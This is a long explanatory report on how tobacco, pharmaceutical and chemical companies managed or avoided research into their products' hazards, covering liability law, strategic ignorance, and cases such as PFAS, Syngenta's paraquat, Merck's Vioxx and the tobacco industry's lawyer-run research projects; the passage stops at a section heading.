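# How tobacco, drug and chemical companies controlled or avoided research into the hazards of their products

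## How companies come to hold the evidence about their own products

A company that makes a cigarette, a drug or an industrial chemical is usually among the first to find out if the product harms people, and it can often find out more cheaply than anyone else. Research into a product's hazards therefore tends to begin inside the firm or with the firm's money. Courts, historians and public health researchers have documented many cases in which firms managed that research to limit the damage to themselves, or chose not to do it. The fullest records concern the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, mostly in the United States, so most of the relevant law is American.

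### Why the maker learns first

Companies hold this evidence partly because they are closest to the product. The manufacturer knows what is in it, including contaminants that no label lists, and what leaves the factory as waste. Its workers handle the material every day, so a rash may appear among them long before a customer complains. The legal scholar Wagner (2004) adds in *Commons Ignorance* that even a firm that has not yet studied a hazard knows roughly where to sample and can do so at lower cost than outsiders. The firm can also keep others from investigating. Trade secret law lets a manufacturer withhold a product's contents and its test data, and government inspectors normally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a plant.

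A company's information advantage is greatest for harms that are slow and invisible. Wagner points out that it disappears once everyone can see the harm, as when a badly designed building collapses, and that a factory owner may know no more than anyone else about how the factory's emissions affect the global climate.

Complaints are an important source of evidence about drugs because a trial before approval follows a limited number of patients for a limited time. Rare or slow-developing side effects may emerge only when many more people take the drug for longer. Doctors and patients who suspect a side effect can report it to the manufacturer or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they don't have to. The manufacturer must pass the reports it receives to the FDA. According to the FDA, individual reports are the most common source of the information companies use to update the safety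 information on drug labels.

Companies can know about a product's hazards decades before the public health community does, as happened with PFAS, the heat- and stain-resistant compounds used in Teflon and Scotchgard. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared 39 internal industry documents with the published literature on these chemicals. They found that by 1970 the industry knew PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". Their summary says the industry was forty years ahead of the public health community, but their detailed results give a lead of 21 years or more. The figure depends on what counts as public knowledge, because scattered reports of sick workers and poisoned laboratory rats had appeared from the 1950s on.

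*Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* reports that DuPont and 3M conducted or sponsored much of the limited early research on PFAS. Some of it was published, including a 1980 study by 3M's medical director that found raised levels of fluorochemicals in the blood of the company's plant workers and concluded that the exposure had caused no ill health. Researchers outside the companies had less to work with. Gaber and colleagues note that researchers wanted radioactively labelled PFOA, one of the main PFAS, to trace the compound through the body, but nobody sold it until at least 1990.

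### The six steps of a hazard finding

Before the people who could act on a hazard hear of it, someone has to ask whether the product does harm, someone has to pay for a study, and researchers have to run it, record what they find, publish it and report it to the authorities. A company can intervene at any of these steps, and intervention at the first is the easiest to overlook. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* gives an example from the sugar industry, whose internal documents from 1959 to 1971 show it funding research into a vaccine against tooth decay and into enzymes that break up plaque. That work drew attention away from eating less sugar.

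| Step | What a company can do | Cases from the three industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asking the question | Leave it unasked | Products whose makers never tested them |
| 2. Funding the study | Pay only for safe topics, or let lawyers choose the projects | Tobacco research under the direction of lawyers |
| 3. Running it | Delay the work or stop it | Philip Morris's nicotine laboratory, which the company closed in 1984; drug safety studies that start late or never finish |
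| 4. Recording it | Keep results off paper, or destroy the paper | Document destruction that led to court sanctions; Purdue Pharma's claim not to have known of the abuse of its painkiller OxyContin |
| 5. Publishing it | Hold the results back | The secrecy agreement among makers of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic |
| 6. Reporting it to authorities | Tell them late, in part or not at all | Vinyl chloride and OxyContin again |

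Some of these cases involve more than one step. The dispute over Purdue, for instance, concerns both what the company's records contained and what its executives told officials.

The table shows two kinds of conduct. In controlled research, the study takes place, but the company manages its questions, location, publication or records to limit the damage to itself. In avoided research, the company could do the study but chooses not to or delays it. Undone science is a wider term for research that those affected would find useful but that nobody funds or carries out. Avoidance can occur only in the first three steps, because after that a result exists and the company can only manage it. Philip Morris's laboratory is an example of both kinds, because the company first kept the laboratory's findings unpublished and then ended the work.

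Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) make much the same distinction in *The Science for Profit Model*. They reviewed 68 publications on corporate influence over science and sorted what they found into 64 tactics, which recur across eight industries. One tactic is to carry out "risky" research covertly, so that the company can hide or abandon the results. Another is to prevent such research. Legg and colleagues searched for tactics they had not yet seen and did not draw a representative sample, so their list shows what companies have done but is little help in judging how often they do it.

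Whether a company suppressed a study or never commissioned one also affects what anyone can later prove. A suppressed study usually leaves a protocol, some invoices and a few people who remember it. If nobody commissioned the study, there may be a memo explaining why, but more often there is no record.

### Three industries, three starting points

The research a company must do before selling a product depends on the product, and the rules are strictest for drugs. Since 1938, American companies have had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug is safe before marketing it, and since 1962 they have also had to provide evidence that it works. The company normally pays for and organises the trials, so the party with the most to lose from a bad result largely controls the hazard research that the law requires.

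For most of the twentieth century, American manufacturers could sell most industrial chemicals without testing them for toxicity. Congress did not pass a general law on the subject, the Toxic Substances Control Act, until 1976. Wagner found that even in 2004, manufacturers had to run toxicity tests only on certain new products, such as pesticides and chemicals already under suspicion, and on a smaller set of existing ones. The law did not require manufacturers to research most of the other effects of their activities on health and the environment.

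For decades, neither regime covered cigarettes. The 1976 chemicals statute exempts tobacco by name. For most of the century, the FDA said it had no authority over cigarettes. It claimed that authority in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power. Congress did not put cigarettes under the FDA until 2009.

Skipping a safety study therefore has different consequences in the three industries. A drug company cannot lawfully sell a drug without safety trials. In 1960, a chemical or cigarette company that skipped toxicity tests usually broke no regulation, though it risked being sued.

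### What the law counts as knowing

A person injured by a product can sue the maker for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A ladder company that never checks its rungs and sells a ladder with a cracked one is negligent. Under strict liability, if the ladder left the factory with a dangerous defect that injures someone, the company must pay even if its inspectors did everything right.

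Negligence and strict liability are similar when the complaint is that the maker gave no warning, because nobody can warn of a danger that was impossible to discover. In both kinds of case, American courts generally ask whether the company knew or should have known of the danger. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the law treats a firm as knowing what it ought to have found out. If trade journals have reported for years that a solvent damages nerves, a paint maker that uses the solvent cannot defend itself by saying that nobody there read them. In 1991, in the asbestos case *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas*, the California Supreme Court held that strict liability for failure to warn requires actual or constructive knowledge. The court reasoned that a manufacturer would otherwise become the virtual insurer of its product's safe use.

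In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, gave a leading answer to how much a manufacturer should have known about the hazards of its product. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and blew the dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of the day. He and the other insulators told each other that the dust dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and the next year they found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He died before the trial.

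The asbestos insulation manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. They relied on a 1945 survey of naval shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis. But 95 percent of the men surveyed had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to appear. One of the manufacturers' expert witnesses agreed that the danger of inhaling asbestos dust was common knowledge in the 1930s. The evidence indicated that none of the companies had ever tested its product's effects on the workers who installed it.

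The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict against the manufacturers and held that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert". It must keep abreast of the science, and the law presumes that it knows what scientists have found. It must also test its own product, with research in proportion to the danger, rather than wait for others to report a hazard. The defendants had objected to any independent duty to test, but the court said the duty was well established. The case also shows how similar negligence and strict liability can be. The jury had cleared two of the six companies of negligence but found them strictly liable for the same missing warning. The court called this inconsistency puzzling but let it stand.

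A decade earlier the same court had upheld a verdict for cigarette makers in *Lartigue v. R J Reynolds Tobacco Company*. The trial judge had told the jury that a maker's implied warranty did not cover harmful effects that no human skill or foresight could reveal. *Borel* is consistent with this, since neither case makes a company liable for dangers it could not have discovered, but the later ruling emphasised the company's own duty to look for them. That duty is easiest to enforce when other people have already published on the hazard, and an expert in *Borel* could point to "dozens and dozens" of articles from before 1935. If nobody has studied a product, the injured person has to show what a test would have revealed, which is hard to do without the test.

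Some laws, especially criminal statutes, apply only to people who actually knew a fact, so constructive knowledge is not enough. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly fills this gap by treating a person who deliberately avoids confirming a suspected fact as knowing it. The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). In that case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French company's deep fryer and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It hired a lawyer to check whether the copy infringed any American patents, but did not tell the lawyer that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed the French company's patent, and Pentalpha later argued that it had not known about the patent.

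For wilful blindness, the justices required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person is one who should have known of such a risk but did not. Pentalpha lost by eight votes to one because its conduct met the test for wilful blindness. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as blameworthy as those who know, and suggested that it might depend on their reasons.

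The words "deliberate actions" matter a great deal for hazard research. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the lower court's looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. A chemical company that hid a formula from its own toxicologist would resemble Pentalpha, but one that suspects a problem and never orders the study has arguably taken no action.

### How the documents come out

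Before a civil trial in the United States, each side must hand over relevant documents, a stage called discovery. A worker who sues over a solvent can demand the company's toxicity tests, the memos about them and the letters from other workers who fell ill. Wagner concludes that, because anything in its files may be disclosed, a manufacturer is better off not having such information unless a specific rule requires it to generate it. Staying uninformed to gain this kind of advantage is known as strategic ignorance.

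The main limit on discovery is legal privilege, which lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and material prepared for litigation. The worker's lawyers will get to read test results that the solvent company's chemist sends to the head of research, but normally not a letter in which the chemist asks the company's lawyer for advice about the lawsuit. Privilege exists so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers, and it lapses when they use the lawyers to further a crime or fraud. It also gives companies a motive to put lawyers in charge of science. Legg and colleagues found that lawyers managed research programmes and advised companies to limit what staff write to one another and to store scientific documents where opponents cannot obtain them through discovery.

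Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from documents that lawsuits forced companies to release. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, searched the literature up to April 2011 and found 361 studies that drew on companies' internal papers. In 350 of them (97 percent), the papers had become available through litigation. Gagnon and Dong (2023), in *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, examined 37 studies of drug companies and found that almost all had obtained most of their internal documents from legal proceedings. Dong and Gagnon (2025), in *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, found the same for 15 of 18 studies of chemical companies. Robert Bilott, the attorney who first successfully sued DuPont over PFAS, gathered the PFAS papers in discovery,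 and they are now in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco.

*When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) concludes that when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge a product, suing them is sometimes the only way to encourage safety. But lawsuits make only some files public. Of the 361 studies that Wieland and colleagues found, 325 concerned tobacco and 20 concerned drug companies. The European Environment Agency suggests that industry may dominate the known examples of manipulated science partly because companies' documents came to light.

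## Deciding not to study a product

People who live beside a chemical plant may ask what its emissions do to their lungs and find that nobody has studied it. Such missing research is called "undone science". Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) note in *Undone Science* that social movements and other civil society groups are often the ones who point out these gaps.

The term does not imply a motive. Research costs money, and Frickel and colleagues argue that because elites set the agendas of public and private funders, science tends to follow the interests of people who already have power. People also disagree about whether a given gap is a loss. A company or scientists in a field may regard the knowledge a campaign group wants as "negative knowledge", meaning that it is dangerous or not worth pursuing.

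Sometimes nobody could do the missing research, even if it were funded. In the 1990s, industry and government officials in the United States and Canada wanted to judge chlorinated chemicals one at a time. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a body that advises both governments, wanted to presume the whole class harmful. Supporters of this presumption pointed out that there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of such substances, by-products and breakdown products, far more than anyone could test. On this view, calling for more research on each chemical only prolongs a system that cannot work.

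Activists and political hostility, as well as companies, can keep research from happening. Frickel and colleagues report interviews with 41 leading researchers. One would not work with primates for fear of animal rights activists. Others wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but said political hostility had made the subject taboo.

Unlike undone science, strategic ignorance always benefits someone. The sociologist Linsey McGoey, who introduced the phrase to her field, defined it in New Humanist magazine as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) examined the FDA's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and concluded that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over who can claim to have known least about a drug.

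Undone science and strategic ignorance overlap, but each covers cases that the other does not. If toxicologists have never thought of studying a solvent, and its users wish they would, that is undone science, and the maker may know as little as anyone else. If the maker then tells a court that there is no evidence against the solvent, it is exploiting a gap it did not create. A chief executive who tells her staff not to send her the test results is strategically ignorant even though the scientists have finished their work.

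Avoided research, which a firm could do but does not, may be either, both or neither, depending on who wants the answer and why the firm avoided the study. The firm's reasons are hard to discover. McGoey told New Humanist that nobody knows how often strategic ignorance works, because the most successful examples never come to light.

### How liability can reward ignorance

One reason for a manufacturer to avoid learning about its product's hazards is that opponents in a lawsuit can demand its files through discovery. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found a deeper reason in the rules on proving causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after using a product has to show that the product more likely than not caused it. Courts differ on what evidence they accept, but all require some scientific research showing that the product can cause that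 kind of injury.

The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. The injured person usually has neither the money nor the time, and government laboratories test few substances. By 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 chemicals that agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years. So if the manufacturer does not test, the injured person's claim will probably fail for lack of evidence. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". The duty to test that the Fifth Circuit recognised in *Borel* helps little, because a claimant who proves a breach recovers nothing unless she also proves that the product made her ill.

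A manufacturer that tests its product may produce evidence that is later used against it. Some courts allow a defence if the research was state of the art, meaning that it used all the knowledge available at the time. Other courts do not, and the claimant usually chooses where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses the defence and its opponents can still use the bad results. Wagner calls this the "penalty for knowledge".

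She limits the argument to slow, hidden harms. It may not hold if a product injures people immediately, or if it causes a rare disease that doctors can trace to a single substance.

Her evidence that companies respond to these incentives is mostly that they had done little testing. More than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. The law required companies to test pesticides and drugs, and a 1984 National Research Council study found enough information for at least a partial hazard assessment of 94 percent of pesticides and 92 percent of drugs. It found enough for only about 10 percent of unregulated chemicals. These figures are good evidence that liability alone had not produced much testing, but weaker evidence that liability discouraged it, because a company that nobody could sue would also have little reason to pay for toxicity studies.

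*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) had reached the more reassuring conclusion that a firm under strict liability will obtain the right amount of information about risk. The firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it knew of the danger, so information that prevents harm is worth as much to the firm as to society. Under a negligence rule, the result depends on whether courts judge the firm's care by what it knew or by what it should have found out.

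Wagner objects that Shavell wrongly assumes injured people can get evidence from sources other than the manufacturer. They therefore disagree mainly on a factual question, how much a firm lowers its chance of being held liable by not testing.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a product has a hidden hazard with probability *p*. If the hazard exists and a court holds the firm liable, the firm pays *L*. A study that would reveal the hazard costs *c*, and withdrawing the product costs *K*. The chance of being held liable for a real hazard is *q0* if the firm never tested, and *q1* if it tested, found the hazard and kept selling.

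A firm that does not test expects to pay *p·q0·L*. A firm that tests pays *c* for certain. If it finds the hazard, it then chooses the cheaper of withdrawing the product and selling on at the risk of a lawsuit, so its total expected cost is *c + p·min(K, q1·L)*. Testing pays only if

*p·q0·L > c + p·min(K, q1·L)*.

The table gives the firm's expected costs under three assumptions about liability, with *p* = 0.2, *L* = $1,000 million, *c* = $5 million, *K* = $300 million and *q1* = 0.6.

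| Assumption | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested hazards are hard to prove (*q0* = 0.1) | $20m | $65m | Not testing |
| Untested hazards are as easy to prove as tested ones (*q0* = 0.6) | $120m | $65m | Testing |
| The firm pays for all harm (*q0* = *q1* = 1) | $200m | $65m | Testing |

The top row is Wagner's case and the bottom row is Shavell's. With these numbers, the firm switches to testing once *q0* exceeds 0.325. In Wagner's case, not testing saves the firm $45 million. But if *L* equals the full harm to the injured, not testing leaves them with an expected $200 million of harm, and the firm will pay for only a tenth of it.

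Making the study cheaper does not change the outcome in the top row. Even if someone else paid for it, testing would cost the firm $60 million, because the firm would have to withdraw the product if the result were bad. A competitor's study could change the outcome by giving injured people the evidence they lack, which would raise *q0* for every firm that sells the product. The whole industry would therefore have a reason to prefer that none of its members test. This is one possible explanation for the tobacco companies' alleged agreement against in-house animal research.

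In the model, a clean result has no value, although companies use such results to reassure customers, satisfy regulators and defend lawsuits. The model also assumes that the study is never wrong and that the firm cannot add a warning or change the formula, either of which might cost far less than withdrawal. Withdrawing the product ends all liability in the model, but in reality the firm would remain liable for past sales. The model leaves out punishment for knowingly selling a dangerous product, duties to report bad results, and employees' consciences. It also leaves out the passage of time. Outsiders may take 20 years to discover the hazard, and Wagner notes that by then the managers who put off the study may have moved to other jobs.

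Several of the factors the model omits favour testing, so it cannot show how often firms choose ignorance. It does show why a reformer would concentrate on *q0*. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should make corporations investigate what they have deliberately left unexamined. She builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's proposal for a "knowledge remedy", which would use lawsuits to obtain the missing research as well as compensation.

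### Syngenta and the measurement of paraquat in the brain

Paraquat is a weedkiller that the British company ICI launched in 1962 and its successor Syngenta still sells. Swallowing even a little can kill. Thousands of people claim in American lawsuits that long-term exposure at lower levels gave them Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, a chemical it needs to control movement. Syngenta and Chevron, whose predecessor distributed paraquat in the United States until 1986, deny that it causes the disease.

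Around 2000, researchers in American universities and institutes reported that paraquat injections killed about a quarter to a third of the cells relevant to Parkinson's disease in mice. *Paraquat & Parkinson's Disease*, a set of internal Syngenta slides from about 2004 that became public in 2022, describes the company's response. Its scientists planned to repeat the experiments and publicly refute the findings if they could not reproduce them. Otherwise, they would look for a dose that had no effect and use it to build a "defensive position" for paraquat, which was then Syngenta's second-best-selling product.

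According to the same slide, the team had "avoided measuring PQ [paraquat] levels in the brain". Steve Tillery, a lawyer for people suing Syngenta, read out the reason when he questioned the company's scientist Philip Botham under oath: any detection of paraquat in the brain, "no matter how small", would "not be perceived externally in a positive light". The New Lede (2022), an environmental news site, published the transcript.

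Botham agreed that the slide said this and that some people at the time had felt it was right. He added that it was not the company's position today and had not been its position "at a later time". Tillery cut him off when he began to describe the research that followed.

Syngenta already had evidence that some paraquat could get into the brain. Another slide cites experiments with radioactively labelled paraquat in rats and mice, in which less than 0.05 percent of the dose reached the brain. Gillam and Uteuova report in *Secret "Paraquat Papers" reveal corporate tactics to protect weed killer* that ICI's files held autopsy results from the late 1960s showing paraquat in the brains of people who had swallowed it. But Syngenta passed up the chance to measure paraquat in the brains of its own mice, treated as in the disputed experiments. That measurement could have related the amount in the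 brain to any loss of cells.

The slide is unusually direct evidence that the company avoided research, because it gives the motive in the company's own words. But it covers one measurement in one period, and Botham's testimony suggests that the policy changed. Gillam and Uteuova, who are critical of Syngenta, also say that the documents they reviewed do not show that the company's scientists or executives believed paraquat could cause Parkinson's.

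A more serious charge is that Syngenta withheld results from research it did carry out. Its first mouse study found no statistically significant loss of cells, a result the company made public. According to Gillam and Uteuova, Syngenta scientist Louise Marks then repeated the work with an automated counting method like the one outside researchers used, and twice found a significant loss. Botham's testimony indicates that Syngenta did not tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about this until 2019, after Tillery had threatened to do so himself. Withholding these results counts as controlled research in this report, because the work had been done.

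Syngenta replies that Marks injected a particular breed of mouse with nearly lethal doses, which reveals little about people who use paraquat at work. The EPA also considers injection studies a poor guide to workers' everyday exposure, according to Investigate Midwest. APVMA's *Paraquat final regulatory decision* (June 2026) reviewed newer research and found no effects related to Parkinson's at doses below those on which the Australian regulator already bases its safety limits.

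The American litigation was still open in late 2026. SEJ's *Syngenta Settles Bellwether US Trial Over Paraquat Links To Parkinson's* reports that Syngenta had avoided what would have been the first public trial, in Philadelphia, by settling with a retired landscaper just before it opened. Syngenta and Chevron have also tried to move cases out of the city's programme for mass injury claims. The plaintiffs oppose the move, arguing that the companies have already tried it once and failed, according to Law360's *Syngenta, Chevron Bids To Move Paraquat Cases Opposed*.

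*Judge Pressures Parkinson's Victims To Accept Syngenta Paraquat Deal* (SEJ, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal judge overseeing the nationwide cases was pressuring plaintiffs who had not accepted Syngenta's offer. *Syngenta's efforts to settle US herbicide litigation rejected by hundreds of plaintiffs* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports that by the end of September the company had set aside hundreds of millions to settle, but hundreds of claimants were still refusing.

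A ruling about another weedkiller may weaken their position. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that people cannot sue Bayer in state courts for failing to warn that Roundup could cause cancer, because federal regulations do not require such a warning and states may not add to the label. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* (Lieb, 2026) describes the decision as undercutting a central argument in the Roundup cases. Federal law governs paraquat's label too, so Syngenta has reason to invoke the ruling. The ruling may not help against a claim that paraquat is too dangerous to sell with any label.

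### Merck and the heart trial of Vioxx

The drug company Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. The next year it received the results of VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients that tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but the patients who took it had about four times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen.

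Because no group in the trial took a placebo, the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck publicly favoured the second explanation. A placebo-controlled trial designed to count heart attacks could have tested it.

Merck's executives considered such a trial in May 2000 but did not go ahead with it. In November 2004 the *New York Times* reported that, according to a slide prepared for their meeting, there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study", the data would not arrive during the critical period, and the implied message was "not favorable".

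Merck decided instead to collect heart data from placebo-controlled trials it was running for other purposes. One of these tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx and 26 of those on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, about four and a half years after it learned of the VIGOR results.

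That November, Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told a Senate committee that the company had believed the drug was safe, had disclosed its results promptly and had kept studying the question. In 2006 an investigation that Merck's board had commissioned from a former federal judge, John Martin, concluded that the company's managers had acted with integrity and had legitimate reasons for their decisions.

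The colon trial supports both sides. Merck was using it to collect placebo-controlled evidence about the heart, which a company determined to stay ignorant would hardly do. But the trial also showed that a study of fairly ordinary size could detect the danger, so the question was answerable in 2000. The slide proves that someone presented commercial reasons to the executives, but not that those reasons decided the matter. It is perhaps fairest to say that Merck put off the direct test and relied on slower, indirect ones while it went on selling the drug.

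By 2007, Merck had won most of the American Vioxx cases that went to trial. That year it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the injury claims, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay $950 million to resolve government claims. The criminal charge concerned its promotion of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, not the lack of a heart trial.

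### Honest reasons for not doing a study

Cost alone can justify leaving a question unanswered. In the invented example above, even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would skip the $5 million study if it thought the chance of a hazard was below about 0.7 percent, because the study would cost more than it could be expected to save. A low prior probability is therefore a good reason not to test if the estimate is honest, but the firm usually makes that estimate itself.

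Neither reason explains the Syngenta slide very well. The scientists were already dosing mice and removing their brains, so one more measurement would probably have added little to the cost. They had some reason to expect the measurement to find nothing, since paraquat carries an electric charge and charged molecules do not easily pass from the blood into the brain. But if they had been confident of that result, they would have had no need to avoid the measurement.

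The risk of false alarms is a better defence of not testing. Suppose a firm thinks the chance of a hazard is 2 percent, and its test always detects a real hazard but gives a false alarm for one safe product in 20. About 71 percent of its alarms will then be false. If the firm has to withdraw the product after every alarm, the expected cost of testing in the example rises from $11 million to nearly $26 million. The expected harm from not testing is $20 million, so even a firm that paid for all of that harm would be right not to test. The argument is weaker when a firm can repeat the test before it acts, as it often can, but customers and newspapers may not wait for the second result.

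Syngenta had roughly this worry, that outsiders might treat a trace of paraquat in a mouse's brain as proof that the animal was ill, even though it does not show this. The company could have answered them by showing how much paraquat does damage and how much does not, and it already planned to look for a harmless dose. Leaving out the brain measurement made that answer less informative.

Sometimes no feasible study would settle the question. Wagner calls this uncertainty "trans-scientific" and distinguishes it from uncertainty that companies could remove by ordinary testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million at the dose people receive, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Researchers instead give higher doses to fewer animals and then argue about what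 the results mean for people.

A study that is too small can also do harm if readers mistake its failure to find danger for evidence of safety. The shipyard survey in *Borel* could mislead in the same way because it was done too early. A trial would need roughly 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of heart attacks from 0.5 to 1 percent. A company that refuses to run a trial of 200 people may be protecting itself, but it may also be right that the trial would be too small to detect such an increase.

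An early example from the paraquat files is hard to classify. In 1975 a toxicologist at Chevron, worried about lawsuits, asked ICI what it knew about permanent injury from the weedkiller. In a reply quoted by Gillam and Uteuova, an ICI scientist wrote, "I do not believe a satisfactory investigation can be made", though he thought the companies could make some plan. His doubt was reasonable, because Parkinson's usually appears late in life and farmers handle many chemicals. But scientists did later investigate. Research from the Agricultural Health Study, a long-running project of several US government agencies, linked paraquat to Parkinson's. Syngenta cites the study's 2020 update, which covered a much larger group of people, in its defense.

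## Tobacco research run by lawyers

A company that avoids research into its product's hazards can't easily keep up with the science, and it can't tell a jury that it tried to find the truth. Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a September 1978 memo that a responsible manufacturer "needs to know the state of the art" but "cannot afford the risk of having in-house work turn sour". The industry dealt with this problem by jointly funding research through an outside body, the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). A bad result would then be CTR's, whereas a company's own study could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the memo and other leaked company papers.

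### A research council with a board of scientists

In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to agree on a response. The following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to have scientists with no interest in the industry screen the proposals. The body they founded, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964. By 1993 it had given out more than $223 million in grants.

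Scientists applied to CTR for ordinary grants, and the members of its Scientific Advisory Board rated the applications. The scientific director then decided whom to fund and how much to pay. Harmon McAllister, who took that post in 1991, explained the procedure as a witness for the companies in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He had never worked for a tobacco company. Before joining CTR he had been a biochemist and then an administrator at a university in Detroit.

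Two presidents of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) had been tobacco company lawyers. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* records that Henry Ramm, who became president in 1971, had spent 24 years at R.J. Reynolds, first as an attorney. His successor, Addison Yeaman, had been general counsel of Brown & Williamson, where he wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive.

### The special projects

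CTR also paid for "special projects", which the board of scientists did not screen. The fullest account of them is in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (Kessler, 2006), the opinion in which federal judge Gladys Kessler found the companies liable for racketeering after a nine-month trial. She found that the projects' main purpose was to obtain and develop favourable witnesses for Congress, regulators and the courts, and to support the industry's public statements. The opinion has separate sections on witness development, special projects and the lawyers' accounts. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* reproduces many of her findings.

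Lawyers developed most of the projects. Two outside firms, Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan in New York and Shook, Hardy & Bacon in Kansas City, reviewed possible research and recommended what to fund. Scientists could also approach the firms directly. In 1965 Alvan Feinstein of Yale wrote to the lawyer Edwin Jacob, asking for money to study data indicating that cancers were clinically no worse in smokers than in non-smokers.

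The law firm then wrote to the general counsel of the six companies, the main members of the Committee of Counsel. If they approved, the companies paid for the work through a separate fund at CTR. In return, the companies could see a scientist's papers before a journal or regulator did, and had some influence over what was released.

CTR's scientific director also looked at the proposals. At a meeting of company lawyers in September 1981, Jacob explained that projects the director liked became CTR special projects, and the lawyers paid for the others themselves. One account they used for this was Special Account No. 4. At a meeting in January 1978, participants were advised not to discuss its details in writing and to telephone with any questions. If a company did not answer a letter about the account by the given date, the others assumed it had agreed.

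| | Ordinary CTR grant | CTR special project | Special Account No. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the work | Scientific director, on the board's advice | Company general counsel, on the advice of outside law firms | The same lawyers |
| Who handled the money | CTR | CTR | A law firm |
| Main use | Research at universities and hospitals | Research for possible use in litigation | Expert witnesses' fees and expenses, and some research |

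The companies paid about $18.3 million into the special projects fund between 1966 and October 1990, with Philip Morris and Reynolds contributing about $6 million each. The total was equal to only about 8 percent of what CTR had given in grants by 1993, but the companies needed only a few witnesses, and some were expensive. By March 1988 CTR had paid the firm of one researcher, Theodor Sterling, more than $2.5 million for six special projects.

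### From a rejected application to Congress

In 1981 CTR rejected an ordinary grant application from Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University. The industry's lawyers then approved special project money for his research on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer. The topic suited them because evidence that lung cancer runs in families or comes from polluted air would help the industry argue that cigarettes were not to blame. Rothschild later testified for the industry before Congress.

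Asked about the money, Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times that he did not think anyone had restricted his findings and that "there was no quid pro quo". This may well be true. In 1978, before he received the grant, he had co-written an article that called various recommendations dubious, including doctors' advice to eliminate cigarettes completely. The lawyers could look for scientists who already doubted the case against smoking and fund their continued work, without needing to change their minds.

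The same files show that such scientists could also be useful outside Congress. Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard, regularly received special project money and believed that smoking did not cause heart disease. In May 1979 he visited Australia, where newspapers and television quoted him widely. A lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon passed on reports to Pepples that the visit had been "a great success". The next year, opponents of a smoking control measure in California issued a paper in which several recipients of special project money played down the danger of secondhand smoke. The paper did not disclose their funding.

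Gary Long, a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, replied that the research was not secret and that the scientists were free to publish it. Seltzer said that CTR had also supported research "contrary to the interests of the tobacco companies". Neither reply addresses the missing disclosure. Kessler found that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, had presented special project scientists as independent without mentioning their funding.

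### The 1995 study of the leaked papers

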